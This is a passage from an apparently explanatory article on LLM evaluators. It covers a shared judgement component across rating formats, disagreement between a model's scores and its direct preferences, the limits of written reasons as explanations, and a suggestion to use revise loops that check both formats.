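The transfer worked almost perfectly in Qwen2.5-7B but flipped more than half of the labels in only 7 of the 24 combinations. Feldhus and colleagues think this is because the format-specific branches often don't accept activity patterns from another format. In support, they note that a more targeted change, along a single direction in the shared component, still moved the models' ratings. They acknowledge that transfers could also fail because the supposedly shared activity is partly format-specific. The evidence for a common judgement is therefore strong in one model and mixed in the others.

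The models in this study gave their ratings without writing reasons first, and whether written reasoning changes the shared component's activity is still an open question. A researcher could directly test the claim about the text by changing "the evidence is weak" to "the evidence is strong" in the reasoning and checking whether the component's activity changes.

The signal could also make a revise loop more sensitive. If fixing the named fault moved the signal but left the printed score at 4, the score would be too coarse to show the improvement.

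### Scores that depend on the format

In one example from Feldhus and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B compared two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, the verdicts don't flatly contradict each other, but neither fits two descriptions of the same scene.

The disagreement between formats is widespread. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* checked whether the answer an evaluator scored higher was also the one it preferred in a direct comparison. GPT-5-Chat's scores and preferences matched in 77.7% of the easier pairs and 41.5% of the harder ones, and no other evaluator did better on either set. Without ties, random choices would match half the time, so the low figures on the harder pairs probably include many tied scores.

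Such differences are hard to explain in written reasoning. An evaluator normally justifies its verdict by describing the text, for instance by saying that one description leaves out a detail. But the text is the same in both formats, so nothing in it can explain why the verdicts differ. A full explanation would have to mention the format, and an evaluator that sees only one format can't compare them. Its reasons may still be faithful about why this text scored lower than another in the same format.

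A revise loop would not detect the problem either, because both of its scores use the same format. Running the loop with both scores and direct comparisons would help. If adding better evidence raises an essay's score from 4 to 6 and also makes the evaluator prefer the new version in a direct comparison, the complaint about evidence probably reflects the evaluator's underlying judgement. If only the score rises, the complaint may apply only to scoring.
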